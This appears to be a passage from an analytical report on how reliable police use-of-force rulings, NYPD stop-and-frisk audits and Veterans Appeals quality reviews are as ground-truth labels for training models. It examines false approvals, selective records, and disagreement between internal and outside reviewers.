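The district attorney and the commission answered different questions. In the United States, the constitutional test for police force comes from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. Force passes if it was *objectively reasonable*, meaning that a reasonable officer at the scene, knowing what the officer who used force knew, could have used it. Judges must allow for split-second decisions and avoid hindsight. The Court added that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

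LAPD's *2024 Los Angeles Police Department Use of Force Year-End Review* describes how the department builds on that test. Under department policy, reviewers judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable Los Angeles officer with similar training and experience. Officers must also try to calm a situation when they safely can, give a warning where feasible, and use force in proportion to the threat. They may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury or to catch certain dangerous suspects. Reviewers can also consider the choices that led up to the shooting, and the commission can therefore fault an officer who broke no law.

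The commission has not said which of these requirements the officers who shot at Lauren failed to meet. It did find serious tactical mistakes, so the commissioners may have thought that better tactics would have made the shots unnecessary. Whatever their reasoning, "lawful" and "out of policy" can both be correct. A developer who merged the two sets of rulings into a single "proper" label would give this shooting contradictory labels even if nobody had made an error.

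The chief and the commission disagreed in a different way, because they applied the same policy to the same events. If the policy has one right answer in this case, one of them was wrong. But the policy leaves so much to judgment that it may not have one, and then the true status of the case is unclear.

One incident can also contain both proper and improper acts. In April 2020, Officer Toni McBride fired six shots at Daniel Hernandez, who was advancing on her with a box cutter. LAist reports that the chief at the time recommended approving all six, but the commission ruled the last two out of policy because Hernandez was already wounded and on the ground. In a later lawsuit over those two shots, an appeals court ruled that a jury could decide whether they were excessive, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit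 against former LAPD officer* (2026). A dataset with one label per incident would give all six shots the same label.

### What the Los Angeles rulings add up to

The LAPD recorded 52 categorical use-of-force incidents in 2024, of which 29 were shootings at people. Its year-end review omits the rulings on these incidents because the police commission would decide most of them in 2025. The latest complete figures are for 2023, when 66 officers were involved in 34 shootings. In its final findings, the department ruled that 14 of those officers, or 21%, had used lethal force out of policy. For 2022, the figure was 19 of 56 officers, or 34%.

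LAPD's *Department Manual Volume 3 792 Adjudication of Categorical Use of Force Incidents* (2021) requires separate findings on an officer's tactics, drawing of a gun and use of force. An adverse finding on tactics is called "administrative disapproval". The totals below combine four years of the department's tables. The first three rows cover shootings at people, and the last covers guns that went off unintentionally.

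| Finding, 2020–2023 | Officers | Adverse findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 213 | 86 | 40% |
| Drawing or pointing a gun | 213 | 2 | 1% |
| Lethal force | 213 | 60 | 28% |
| Unintentional discharge | 30 | 29 | 97% |

These reviewers faulted officers almost every time a gun went off by mistake, when there is little to argue about, but much less often for deliberate shots. Deliberate shots may be proper more often, or reviewers may have more room to excuse a colleague when the case depends on a judgment about danger.

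The findings on drawing a gun are nearly useless as training labels, because a model that always answered "in policy" would be right 99% of the time. They are also selective labels. LAPD officers pointed guns at 4,069 people in 2024 and shot at 29. The department rules on drawing a gun as part of a categorical case, so the findings mostly cover encounters that ended in serious force. An officer who pointed a gun for no good reason and then put it away would normally get no such ruling. This selection favours cases where drawing a gun looks justified in retrospect.

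The share of officers who received adverse findings on tactics fell from 59% for 2022 shootings to 23% for 2023 shootings. Officers may have improved, the incidents may have been different, or the reviewers may have been more lenient, since three of the five commissioners joined during 2023. Officers who fire in the same incident also often get the same ruling, so each year has fewer independent rulings than officers.

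The tables show final findings but not the recommendations that preceded them, so we can't use them to count how often the board, the chief and the commission disagreed. News reports describe some of these disagreements. In 2024 the board cleared Officer Steelmon for shooting at a man named Lopez, because Steelmon and a colleague both believed Lopez was reaching for a gun. Dominic Choi, the chief at the time, disagreed and said the officers should have pulled back and waited for help. When the commission ruled on the Lauren shooting, it overruled McDonnell for the second time in a few months.

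The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. Police Commission rules officer broke policy with final two shots* (2020) calls it rare for the commission to fault a fatal shooting, and rarer still when the chief recommends clearing the officer. "Rare" seems inconsistent with a 28% rate of adverse findings, although that rate includes shots that wounded people or missed. If the commission rarely faults officers the chief recommends clearing, most of its adverse rulings must follow the chief's recommendation. The commission would then be adopting the chief's view in most cases, whether for or against the officer.

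An adverse ruling doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. Criminal Legal News describes a review covering six years, during which the department fired one officer for breaking its deadly-force policy. Disciplinary panels found all 12 officers who appealed directly to them not guilty of misconduct. A developer who labeled shootings by whether the officer was disciplined, instead of by the commission's ruling, would record far fewer as improper.

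### Lesser force and complaints

Categorical cases made up 3% of the LAPD's recorded force incidents in 2024. The other 1,451 were *non-categorical*, which includes punches, takedowns and most uses of a Taser. A supervisor goes to the scene, decides whether the force is reportable, assigns it one of three levels and investigates it. The watch commander and then the area's commanding officer review the investigation, and the commanding officer can close the least serious cases. The rest go to a bureau commander and then to a central review division. Everyone in this chain works for the department, and the civilian commission has no regular role.

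Anyone who needed thousands of labels would naturally turn to non-categorical cases, but the rulings in those cases rest on less evidence. In 2013 the inspector general examined how the LAPD handled such cases. *LAPD watchdog finds short paper trail on force investigations* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that in most cases the files made it hard to judge how thorough the investigation had been. The department has since introduced body cameras, so the files may be better now.

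Complaints produce a separate set of verdicts, and early-warning models often use sustained complaints as a target. A national Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that large police departments sustained about 8% of complaints about force in 2002, but later research found serious measurement flaws in the survey data, so the figure is a rough guide at best. L.A. Taco reports that the LAPD sustained 701 of about 15,000 allegations of all kinds in 2024, or 4.7%. That is not far from Chicago's 3.1%, though Chicago's figure counts on-duty complaints rather than allegations.

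The LAPD sustained none of more than 1,700 complaints of biased policing that year. A department official told L.A. Taco that the category covers only law-enforcement action taken because of someone's race, gender, religion or other protected trait. To sustain such a complaint, an investigator has to establish an officer's motive, which is very difficult. The department did sustain four complaints about biased remarks, which are easier to prove. A model trained on the biased-policing verdicts would learn to reject every such complaint and would score 100% on that year's data.

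### Whose account do reviewers read?

Reviews of lesser force often start from an account by the officer whose conduct is under review. One of the LAPD's safeguards against relying too much on that account is to move a case to the highest non-categorical level if witnesses' accounts, injuries or video conflict substantially with it. This works only if the supervisor looks for the conflict and recognises it. The LAPD's list of disciplinary penalties for September 2025 includes an official reprimand for a sergeant who failed to identify alleged misconduct while investigating a use of force. Somebody caught that failure, but the entry doesn't show how many others go unnoticed.

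Reviewers may not have to give reasons for their rulings. A City of San Francisco audit found that police supervisors there did not have to explain why they judged that a use of force complied with policy. A developer training an AI on such records would have the verdict but no way to tell whether the supervisor had watched the video or copied the officer's conclusion.

The problem can affect the commission's rulings too. The Los Angeles Times investigation *When information is omitted*, which covers cases from the 1990s, compared the LAPD's summaries of shootings with other evidence. In one case, police said a man named Watson had pointed a gun at an officer, but the summary left out wounds to his right palm that indicated he was not holding one. The commission ruled the shooting in policy, and the city later paid $3.5 million. The ruling was probably a false approval, though the payout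 doesn't prove wrongdoing.

Such a case would be especially harmful as a training example. The summary and the verdict contain the same error, so they are consistent with each other, and neither a careful reader nor an algorithm that looks for odd labels would detect it. Finding the error would require the medical evidence, which the summary doesn't mention.

Critics still accuse the commission of relying on the department's own account. The Korea Daily's *LAPD Officer-Involved Shooting Ruled Justified Despite Violations* says the commission voted three to two to clear the officer who killed Yong Yang, and claims that the commissioners' only reference point was a report signed by the chief. That seems overstated, since the commission says it considers a longer list of materials. But LAPD staff produce most of these, and only the inspector general's advice comes from outside the department.

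### What never enters the records

Police records leave out some force because the rules don't require anyone to report it. In Los Angeles, officers need not file a force report for a firm grip, a joint lock or a push if the person has no injury and doesn't complain of one. Whether an act is reported as force can therefore depend on whether the person complains of an injury.

Changes to these rules can look like changes in behaviour. In September 2024, Portland, Oregon, abolished its lowest category of reviewed force, which covered acts unlikely to cause injury or lasting pain. The city attributes the large fall in its 2025 figures to the new rule. Training data spanning that date would show force becoming rarer and more serious, even if officers' behaviour had not changed.

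Other incidents appear only in a total. LAist found that an LAPD report on crowd-control weapons covered 45 uses of force over six days of protests in June 2025 without describing them individually. The department also published the report about three months late.

Some force breaks the rules but nobody reports it. LAPD policy requires officers to report colleagues who use excessive force, but the department can't count the times they don't. Members of the public may not complain because they are afraid, expect nothing to come of it or don't know how. As with the unappealed insurance refusals, a developer can't assume that a decision was right because nobody challenged it.

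A case can also close, or drop out of the force records, without a finding. L.A. Taco reports that the department recommended firing an employee for racist remarks to colleagues, but the employee resigned before the process ended. The LAPD can also reclassify a death in custody as an ordinary death investigation if the medical examiner attributes it to natural or accidental causes and there is no sign of force, negligence or misconduct. That may be sensible, but it means an official has to decide there was no misconduct before the case leaves the force records.

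Rulings on slow cases are missing from the records until the reviews end. Officers killed Jeremy Flores in July 2025, and the commission cleared them nearly a year later, according to The LA Local (2026). The Chicago Police Department published its *2025 Annual Use of Force Report* before its reviews of that year's incidents were finished. If a developer treats "no violation found yet" as "no violation", they will wrongly count cases still under review as approved, and these may well be the most disputed cases.

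The backlog matters more when the caseload is changing, because a model trained on completed rulings from earlier years would have learned from a different mix of cases. Crosstown's *Murders and robberies tumble in Los Angeles, while police shootings spike* (2026) reports that LAPD shootings rose from 29 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, and that many involved people in mental-health emergencies.

No record can show what would have happened if officers had not used force. Rulings under the policy depend on whether deadly force was necessary, which depends partly on what else the officers could have done. Choi thought the officers in the Lopez case should have waited for help, but nobody can observe how that would have ended. A lender can approve a few applicants at random to learn whether people it would normally reject repay their loans, but a police department can't test the alternatives by deciding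 at random whether to shoot.

The records are also lopsided because the LAPD reviews decisions to use force but has no matching set of rulings on officers who could have used force and held back. In 2024, it documented 1,122,025 contacts with the public and about 1,500 force incidents. The department warns in its policy that failing to use force when it is warranted can endanger people. Training a model only on force reviews would give it almost no examples of that mistake, or of successful restraint.

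### Two explanations for a high approval rate

Reviewers approved lethal force by 153 of the 213 officers in the table, or 72%. One explanation is that most of these shootings were proper. Of the 129 incidents in those four years, the LAPD classified 62 as involving someone who had fired a gun or was holding one ready, and 55 as involving someone with a different weapon. In 11 cases, officers thought they saw a gun but nobody found one. In the remaining case, the person was unarmed but was threatening or causing serious harm. Many of these shootings would probably satisfy any reviewer who accepted the facts as recorded.

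The other explanation is that reviewers are too lenient. They judge colleagues, often from those colleagues' own accounts, under a standard that requires them to allow for pressure and avoid hindsight. The classifications in the last paragraph also came from the department, so they are not independent evidence that the reviewers were right.

Simple arithmetic shows why the approval rate can't settle this. Let *q* be the share of acts that were really improper. As before, *a* is the share of improper acts that reviewers approve and *b* is the share of proper acts that they reject. Then

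share of adverse findings = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

The records give only the number of adverse findings, not how many officers acted improperly or how often the reviewers were wrong. Sixty adverse findings could mean that 60 officers acted improperly and the reviewers made no mistakes. They could also mean that 120 acted improperly and the reviewers missed half of them, or that 20 did and the reviewers caught them all but wrongly faulted 40 of the other 193.

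Ten times as many rulings would make the value on the left-hand side more precise but still leave three unknowns on the right. A higher adverse rate wouldn't prove that reviews had become more accurate either, since reviewers could reach it by faulting more proper shootings.

Evidence about *a* and *b* has to come from a second judgment of the same cases, like those made by a court-appointed monitor in New York and federal investigators elsewhere. Los Angeles may get similar judgments. In September 2026, Mayor Karen Bass ordered an independent firm to examine five years of LAPD force against people in mental-health crises, according to a mayoral release carried by Newsroom America. But she asked the firm to recommend reforms, which it could do without issuing a new verdict on each case.

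## What happens when outsiders judge the same police cases again?

Federal investigators have re-examined use-of-force cases from some American police departments, and a court-appointed monitor has spent more than a decade checking how New York's police stop and search people. The New York data are much better, but they cover stops, frisks and searches, not force.

### Federal investigators and the use of force

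The Justice Department can investigate a local police department that it suspects of a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. After investigating Seattle's police for almost nine months, the Justice Department (2011) announced that they had a pattern of using excessive force. Investigators had examined a sample of the city's force reports from January 2009 to April 2011. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that they judged the force unconstitutional nearly 20% of the time, and Courthouse News reported that they found baton use "either unnecessary or excessive" 57% of the time.

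The 20% figure comes from applying the constitutional test, so reviewers applying a stricter department policy to the same reports would presumably have faulted more of them.

Seattle's officials asked which cases the figure came from. Three months later Mayor Mike McGinn was still asking, and he told KCUR (2012) that the federal government had refused. Without a list, the city could not check the investigators' reasoning or look up how its own supervisors had ruled on each case. About one approval in five was false if supervisors had approved nearly all of the sampled force, but the share was smaller if they had already faulted much of it.

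In 2014 federal investigators concluded that most of the 20 fatal shootings by Albuquerque police officers between 2009 and 2012 were unconstitutional. That is a much worse result than Seattle's, but it covers only deaths, so we can't tell from the two results which department had the worse reviewers.

In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department withdrew its findings about six other police agencies, including those of Phoenix, Memphis and Oklahoma City. It said the earlier investigators had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data, and had wrongly treated statistical disparities as intentional discrimination. It also moved to drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville. Minneapolis's mayor replied that the city would carry out the agreed reforms anyway. The complaint about disparities doesn't affect whether a particular use of force was justified, but the complaint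 about methods might, and settling it would require going back to the individual cases.

### Four sets of verdicts in New York

In New York, researchers can compare different reviewers' verdicts on the same stops. In 2013, a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the New York City Police Department's (NYPD's) stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, and it appointed a monitor. The current monitor is Mylan Denerstein, a lawyer whose team audits about 100 stop reports a month.

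In a *Terry stop*, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, the police detain someone. The officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to make the stop, and can frisk the person only if there is also reasonable suspicion that they are armed and dangerous. A search generally requires the person's consent or probable cause, which takes more evidence than reasonable suspicion.

The first reviewer is the officer's supervisor, usually a sergeant or lieutenant, who has to review every stop report. Executives in the officer's precinct or other command also check reports, and the NYPD's Quality Assurance Section audits a sample from every command. The fourth reviewer, the monitor's team, is the only one outside the department.

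In the first half of 2025, supervisors approved 99% of stops, 95% of frisks and 94% of searches. The monitor's team found 89%, 73% and 73% lawful, as Denerstein reported in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026). The table gives the share each reviewer called unlawful, and its fourth-quarter figures come from Denerstein's *Thirty-Second Report* (2026).

| Reviewer | Stops, first half | Frisks, first half | Searches, first half | Stops, Q4 | Frisks, Q4 | Searches, Q4 |
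|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 1% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Command executives | 8% | 12% | 14% | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Quality Assurance Section | 8% | 19% | 18% | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Monitor | 11% | 27% | 27% | 9% | 24% | 25% |

(Elsewhere in her year-end letter, Denerstein gives the monitor's first-half figures for frisks and searches as 26% and 29%.)

In the first half of the year, reviewers further from the officer were stricter than closer ones, or equally strict. This pattern did not hold in the fourth quarter, when the commands found more unlawful frisks than the department's central auditors did.

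The monitor's own figures also vary from quarter to quarter. Her team found 86% of stops lawful in the first quarter of 2025 and 94% in the third, according to the NYPD Monitor's *Thirtieth Report* (2026). With about 300 stops in each quarter's sample, a change of three points could easily be chance. The fourth-quarter sample included 105 extra stops, made by Community Response Teams or in public housing. Both groups have had below-average records, so that quarter's figures may slightly understate how often stops across the city were lawful.

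### How many unlawful stops did supervisors catch?

Supervisors flagged 1% of stops in the first half of 2025, when 11% were unlawful by the monitor's count. Even if every flag was correct, they caught at most one unlawful stop in eleven, or 9%. In general,

share of unlawful acts caught ≤ share flagged / share unlawful

The numbers are so small that rounding matters, and the true ceiling for stops could be as high as one in seven. The ceiling was 19% for frisks and 22% for searches. By the fourth quarter, the ceilings had risen to 22% for stops and about a third for frisks and searches. Supervisors can raise the ceiling by flagging more acts of any kind, including lawful ones, so the rise might not be progress.

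Finding out what supervisors caught requires comparing their verdicts with outsiders' verdicts stop by stop. The Institute for State and Local Governance at the City University of New York (CUNY ISLG) did this in a court-approved study, *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). It drew a random sample of encounters that body cameras had recorded between March and May 2022. Twelve retired New York State judges reviewed the footage along with any stop reports, arrest reports and radio exchanges. Two judges reviewed each encounter, and a third joined if they disagreed. A ruling that police had acted lawfully or unlawfully needed two votes.

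Of 1,178 reported stops, the judges found 117 without reasonable suspicion and the supervisors found 11. The supervisors could therefore have caught at most 9% of the stops that the judges faulted, about the same maximum as in 2025. Only two stops were on both lists, so they actually caught less than 2%. They also caught only one of 143 unlawful frisks and three of 102 unlawful searches.

The judges thought the other nine stops that supervisors had flagged had a proper basis. The supervisors' eleven stops included two unlawful ones, while eleven chosen at random would have included about one.

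For stops, the supervisors' false-approval rate *a* was about 98% and their false-rejection rate *b* was about 1%. That makes 1 − *a* − *b*, which determines how much more reward proper conduct earns than improper conduct, roughly 0.01, and there were so few flags that the true value might be zero. Developers often give rare labels extra weight in training so that they still affect the model. Doing so with these verdicts would mostly amplify false rejections.

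The supervisors' record is probably poor partly because they mainly review the officer's written report, whereas the judges also watched the footage. A supervisor may have been right that the stop described in a report was lawful, even though the stop shown on the video wasn't.

### Where the false approvals fall

When supervisors approve nearly everything, their false approvals are concentrated in the kinds of stops where officers break the law most often. In New York, how often officers break the law depends heavily on how the stop began. In the first half of 2025, the monitor's team found that 97% of stops were lawful when officers were responding to a 911 or 311 call, but only 79% were when officers acted on their own observations. For searches, the figures were 83% and 53%.

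These *self-initiated* stops make up nearly half of all reported stops. Even if every stop that supervisors flagged was self-initiated, supervisors would have flagged only about 2% of self-initiated stops, although 21% were unlawful.

Specialised units make mostly self-initiated stops. Denerstein reports that 75% of stops by Neighborhood Safety Teams, which look for illegal guns, were lawful, compared with 64% for Public Safety Teams and 92% for ordinary patrol officers. But supervisors called only 1% of the specialised teams' stops unlawful, the same share as for the department as a whole. In another audit, they approved 49 of 50 stops by Community Response Teams, although the monitor's team found only 84% of those units' stops lawful.

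If supervisors approve 99% of stops by every kind of officer, their verdicts overstate the lawful share by 7 percentage points for patrol officers and by 24 for Neighborhood Safety Teams. A model trained to predict those verdicts would learn that both groups are equally likely to act properly. If the verdicts were used as a reward, a system would have almost no incentive to avoid the kind of stop that is most often unlawful.

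The judges' study found the same pattern in 2022. Counting any unlawful act during the encounter, the judges ruled 46% of self-initiated stops unconstitutional, compared with 11% of stops that began with a call, a complainant or a witness. They ruled 36% of stops for suspected illegal weapons unconstitutional, compared with 9% of stops for all other suspected crimes.

About 97% of the self-initiated stops were of Black or Hispanic people, so false approvals of such stops affect almost only them. The researchers could not tell whether Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others to face an unlawful stop in similar circumstances, because officers had stopped too few people of other races for a reliable comparison.

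### The internal auditors

The Quality Assurance Section finds far more unlawful stops than the supervisors do, even though both belong to the same department. Denerstein writes that the section's early audits were much more favourable to the department than the monitor's, and that her team worked with the section to improve them.

For a time, the department's auditors and the court's monitor found similar rates of lawful conduct. Denerstein's *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025) covers about 10,000 stop reports that the department's auditors reviewed between October 2023 and September 2024. They found 89% of stops, 73% of frisks and 67% of searches lawful. The monitor's quarterly rates for the same year average 90%, 74% and 72%, so the department's auditors were slightly stricter on searches.

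They have since moved apart again on frisks:

| Share of frisks called unlawful | Oct 2023 – Sept 2024 | First half of 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Assurance Section | 27% | 19% | 11% |
| Monitor | 26% | 27% | 24% |

By the section's figures, the NYPD more than halved its rate of unlawful frisks. The section also reported that the share of commands with more than 85% of frisks lawful rose from 39% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 71% a year later. Over the same period, the monitor's figure for lawful frisks rose only from 71% to 76%, which she considered too small a change to support a statistical conclusion.

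Denerstein describes the two sets of audits as generally aligned, which is fair for stops, where the latest gap is three points. But the section now finds fewer than half as many unlawful frisks as the monitor does. Differences in sampling may explain some of this, since the section draws from every command and the monitor's latest sample included the extra stops. The monitor's 24% is also based on only 199 frisks, so its margin of error is about six points either way. However, the section also sampled every command in 2024, when the two sets of figures agreed. If a developer had checked the section's verdicts against the monitor's that year and then kept using the section's verdicts as labels, those labels would have been much more lenient by late 2025.

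### What commanders did with the findings

When the section finds an unlawful stop, it sends the result to the officer's command, which has to review it and report what it did. In the first half of 2025 the commands dealt with 305 such stops as follows:

| Response | Stops |
|---|---|
| Gave the officer instructions | 150 |
| Took no action | 97 |
| Rejected the auditors' finding | 29 |
| Entered negative feedback on the officer's record | 21 |
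| Imposed command discipline | 8 |

The same 305 stops would yield anywhere from 8 to 179 "improper" labels, depending on which of these responses a developer treated as a finding of misconduct. The 29 rejections are the most awkward, because in those cases the people being audited overruled the auditor.

The previous year's figures were similar. The section identified 4,458 improper stops, frisks or searches, and commands responded with eight cases of discipline and 110 negative feedback entries. In the remaining cases, they gave instructions or training, or did nothing. In the 46th Precinct, one sergeant was cited 21 times in a year for failing to spot unlawful acts by their team, and the precinct's overall record did not improve.

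Stronger consequences did seem to help in southern Brooklyn, at least briefly. NYPD leaders called in the area's commanders three times between December 2024 and March 2025 to explain unreported stops and other failures. By the third meeting, the commanders had disciplined or reassigned officers with repeated failings and disbanded one specialised team. A check of recent footage then found that only two encounters, or 1%, lacked a required stop report or consent form. The leaders called the commanders in a fourth time in January 2026, because commands were again failing to discipline officers with repeated failings.

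### Stops that nobody reported

Supervisors can only rule on a stop if an officer reports it. The monitor's team looks for unreported stops by watching body-camera footage from encounters that officers filed under other headings. It found no report for 39% of the stops it identified in 2024 and 29% in 2025. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 18%, but that is only 7 of 38 stops. Vital City, a New York policy publication, puts the rate for specialised units such as the Neighborhood Safety Teams above 50%. None of these figures includes stops that officers made with their cameras off.

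CUNY ISLG looked at two groups of encounters. In the group that officers had logged as stops, they had filed no report for 365 of the 1,569 people they stopped, or 23%. In three-quarters of these unreported cases, at least one officer had labelled the recording as a stop.

The other group was encounters that officers had logged as low-level, meaning that the person was supposedly free to leave. The judges found an unreported stop in 3% of them. Officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters in the two months, compared with 3,398 that they logged as stops. About 62% of the sampled encounters in each group met the study's criteria. If the same share of all encounters did, about 3,700 low-level encounters included an unreported stop, compared with about 2,100 encounters that officers had logged as stops. The first number is very rough because it is based on about 20 encounters in the sample,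 but most encounters that included a stop may never have been reported to a supervisor as stops.

Among the encounters that officers had logged as stops, the judges found 71% of unreported stops and 72% of reported ones constitutional. They ruled fewer of the unreported stops unconstitutional (12%, against 22% of the reported ones), partly because they more often lacked the information to decide. These rulings give no sign that officers left their worst stops unreported. But an officer who wanted to hide a stop probably wouldn't label the video as one, and the comparison doesn't cover the low-level recordings or the encounters without footage, where hidden stops are more likely to be found.

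Researchers have started using outsiders' verdicts to search for these missing stops. One team trained models on 2,858 encounters that the monitor's auditors and retired judges had already reviewed. The NYPD Monitor (2026) says such models can distinguish a stop from a lower-level encounter by the language on the footage. This could fill many of the gaps in the records. But if the usual supervisors then reviewed the newly found stops, they would probably approve most of the unlawful ones.

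### Is the monitor just another opinion?

The NYPD's supervisors might reply that the monitor and the judges are simply stricter about the same ambiguous events, and differences in how each group counts could explain part of the disagreement. The monitor treats a frisk as improper if the stop lacked reasonable suspicion, unless the officer had independent grounds for the frisk. A supervisor who assesses the frisk separately would fault fewer frisks. The monitor also leaves out searches that officers make as part of an arrest, which are lawful. CUNY ISLG includes them, which is the main reason it found only 11% of searches unlawful. Neither difference affects the figures for stops, where supervisors and outsiders both ask whether the officer had reasonable suspicion.

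The judges also often disagreed with one another. A third judge had to review 25% of the people in the sample of logged stops. Even then, the panel reached no consensus on 7% of stops and lacked enough information to rule on another 2%. Self-initiated stops ended without a ruling 16% of the time, compared with 3% for other stops. The true status of many of these may be unclear even to experts who have watched the video.

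A rough calculation shows how far the judges' disagreement could distort the results. Suppose each judge gets 15% of stops wrong at random. Two judges will then disagree about a quarter of the time, as these did, and a majority of three will wrongly condemn about 6% of lawful stops. That would explain about 65 of the 117 stops that the judges faulted. If both of the stops that supervisors also caught were among the remaining 52, the supervisors' detection rate would rise from 2% to 4%. An error rate of 15% is a harsh assumption, because some of the disagreements were about whether a stop had happened or whether the footage was good enough to tell. Random mistakes would also affect every type of stop about equally, so they can't explain why the judges faulted 46% of self-initiated stops and 11% of the rest.

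A shared bias among the outsiders is harder to rule out. The judges found no reasonable suspicion for 10% of reported stops in 2022. In the first half of 2025, the monitor's team found 11% unlawful and the department's own auditors found 8%. The auditors' figure is the strongest evidence against such a bias, since they have no obvious motive to exaggerate their colleagues' misconduct. But the monitor's team helped shape how the auditors work, and the previous monitor commissioned the judges' study. If all three groups had picked up the same overly strict reading of the law, their figures would still agree.

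Arrests provide a partial check on the rulings of the monitor's team. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% of the stops the team judged lawful ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of those it judged unlawful. This suggests that the rulings partly reflect how much evidence officers had. But part of the gap exists because stops that begin with an emergency call are more often lawful and also lead to more arrests.

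The evidence is mixed when stops are compared only with others that began the same way. Among stops that began with a call, half of the 206 lawful ones led to an arrest and none of the 12 unlawful ones did, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Among self-initiated stops, 18% of the lawful ones and 8% of the unlawful ones led to an arrest. The 8% represents about two arrests in 26 stops, so this difference could well be chance. Self-initiated stops are also where the supervisors and the monitor disagree most.

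Hindsight may also have influenced the rulings. Footage usually shows how a stop ended, and a reviewer who has just watched an officer find a gun may judge the officer's original suspicion more favorably. A fairer test would have reviewers rule on each stop before they see what the officer found.

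## Do appeals and internal audits make the verdicts more accurate?

New York's internal auditors found many unlawful stops that supervisors had approved, so a second review can produce different verdicts. Researchers have more trouble establishing whether it makes an institution's decisions more accurate, because the cases reviewed again are usually not typical. One American agency chose cases for a second review at random for years, which let researchers measure the effect.

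### A randomised test of quality review

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), mostly about disability payments. It has about 90 judges, and a typical case runs to thousands of pages. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA.

Under the Board's quality review programme, staff attorneys read a random 5 to 10% of draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could then correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce *remands*, which are orders from the court that send a case back to the Board for more work.

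Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, evaluated the programme with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The attorneys read drafts chosen at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been similar apart from the review. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. But the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and with so many cases the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large one.

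The experiment tested the programme as the Board ran it. For more than a decade, the Board's attorneys found no error in 91 to 95% of the drafts they read, so the experiment can't show what a stricter review would have achieved.

### Why the attorneys found so few errors

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". Each error an attorney recorded prompted a correction, but it also lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress. The Board could therefore look more accurate by counting fewer errors, and the errors it didn't count stayed in the decisions sent to veterans. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that performance measures like this one also affect the agency's funding.

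David Ames, one of the researchers, used to run the quality review office. He told Stanford News that some of the Board's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

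The best evidence that the attorneys were lenient comes from decisions that both they and the court examined. Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found defective reasoning in these decisions at one-sixth of the court's rate. Even if every defect they flagged was real, they caught only about 17% of what the court found, so by the court's standard, their false-approval rate for this kind of error was at least 83%.

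A review standard can also weaken without anyone rewriting it. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) warn that pressure to raise accuracy figures may lead reviewers to be less strict. Their draft report, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, written for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, cites an agency whose standard weakened while its official wording stayed the same. A developer who checked only the written definition of an error would not notice the change.

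### Can 94% of decisions be accurate if the court sends most back?

For 2018 the Board reported an accuracy rate of 94%, even though it had decided 62% more cases than the year before. The court sent back all or part of over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it between fiscal years 2019 and 2022. The two rates cover different cases and count different things, so the court's rate does not mean that 80% of the Board's decisions were mistaken.

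The 94% comes from a random sample of all drafts, whereas the court sees only the decisions that veterans appeal, which the Board says are less than 8% of the total. Out of 1,000 decisions, at most about 80 reach the court, and the court sends back about 64. The Board's attorneys would find about 60 errors in the same 1,000. On these numbers alone, both rates could be right, provided that veterans appealed almost exactly the decisions that were wrong.

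When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still sent back three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR. The attorneys and the court mostly found fault with different decisions.

Veterans appealed the decisions passed as error-free about as often as unreviewed ones, according to the same article. This is weak evidence against the review. The attorneys passed about 94% of what they read, so the passed decisions were bound to resemble the average. Even if the court would have sent back the flagged drafts twice as often as the passed ones, it would have sent back the passed ones only about 6% less often than the unreviewed ones.

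The attorneys and the court also counted different things as errors. The attorneys looked for mistakes that the Board calls "undebatable". About three-quarters of the court's reasons for remand were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings. The Board could therefore count a correct but poorly explained refusal as accurate, and the court could still remand it.

The Board has raised other objections to using remands to measure its mistakes. Most remands come from an agreement between the two sides, which the court's clerk approves without a judge ruling on the case. Some remanded decisions followed the law at the time, and the law later changed. The court reverses outright only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Court officials reply that when the VA agrees to a remand, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error, or a need for more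 information. A remand is therefore decent evidence that something was wrong with a decision, but poor evidence that the veteran should have won.

### What later audits found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme a few years later. Curda (2023) told a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits* that the attorneys were by then sampling about 300 drafts a month. An attorney who spotted a possible error had to convince most of the team and its chief before the judge heard about it. The judge could then ignore the advice, and the Board didn't track how often that happened.

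In fiscal year 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the newer of the Board's two appeals systems, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Curda estimated that the Board may have issued as many as 2,220 decisions with errors under that system during the year. The estimate includes only errors that fit the Board's own definition.

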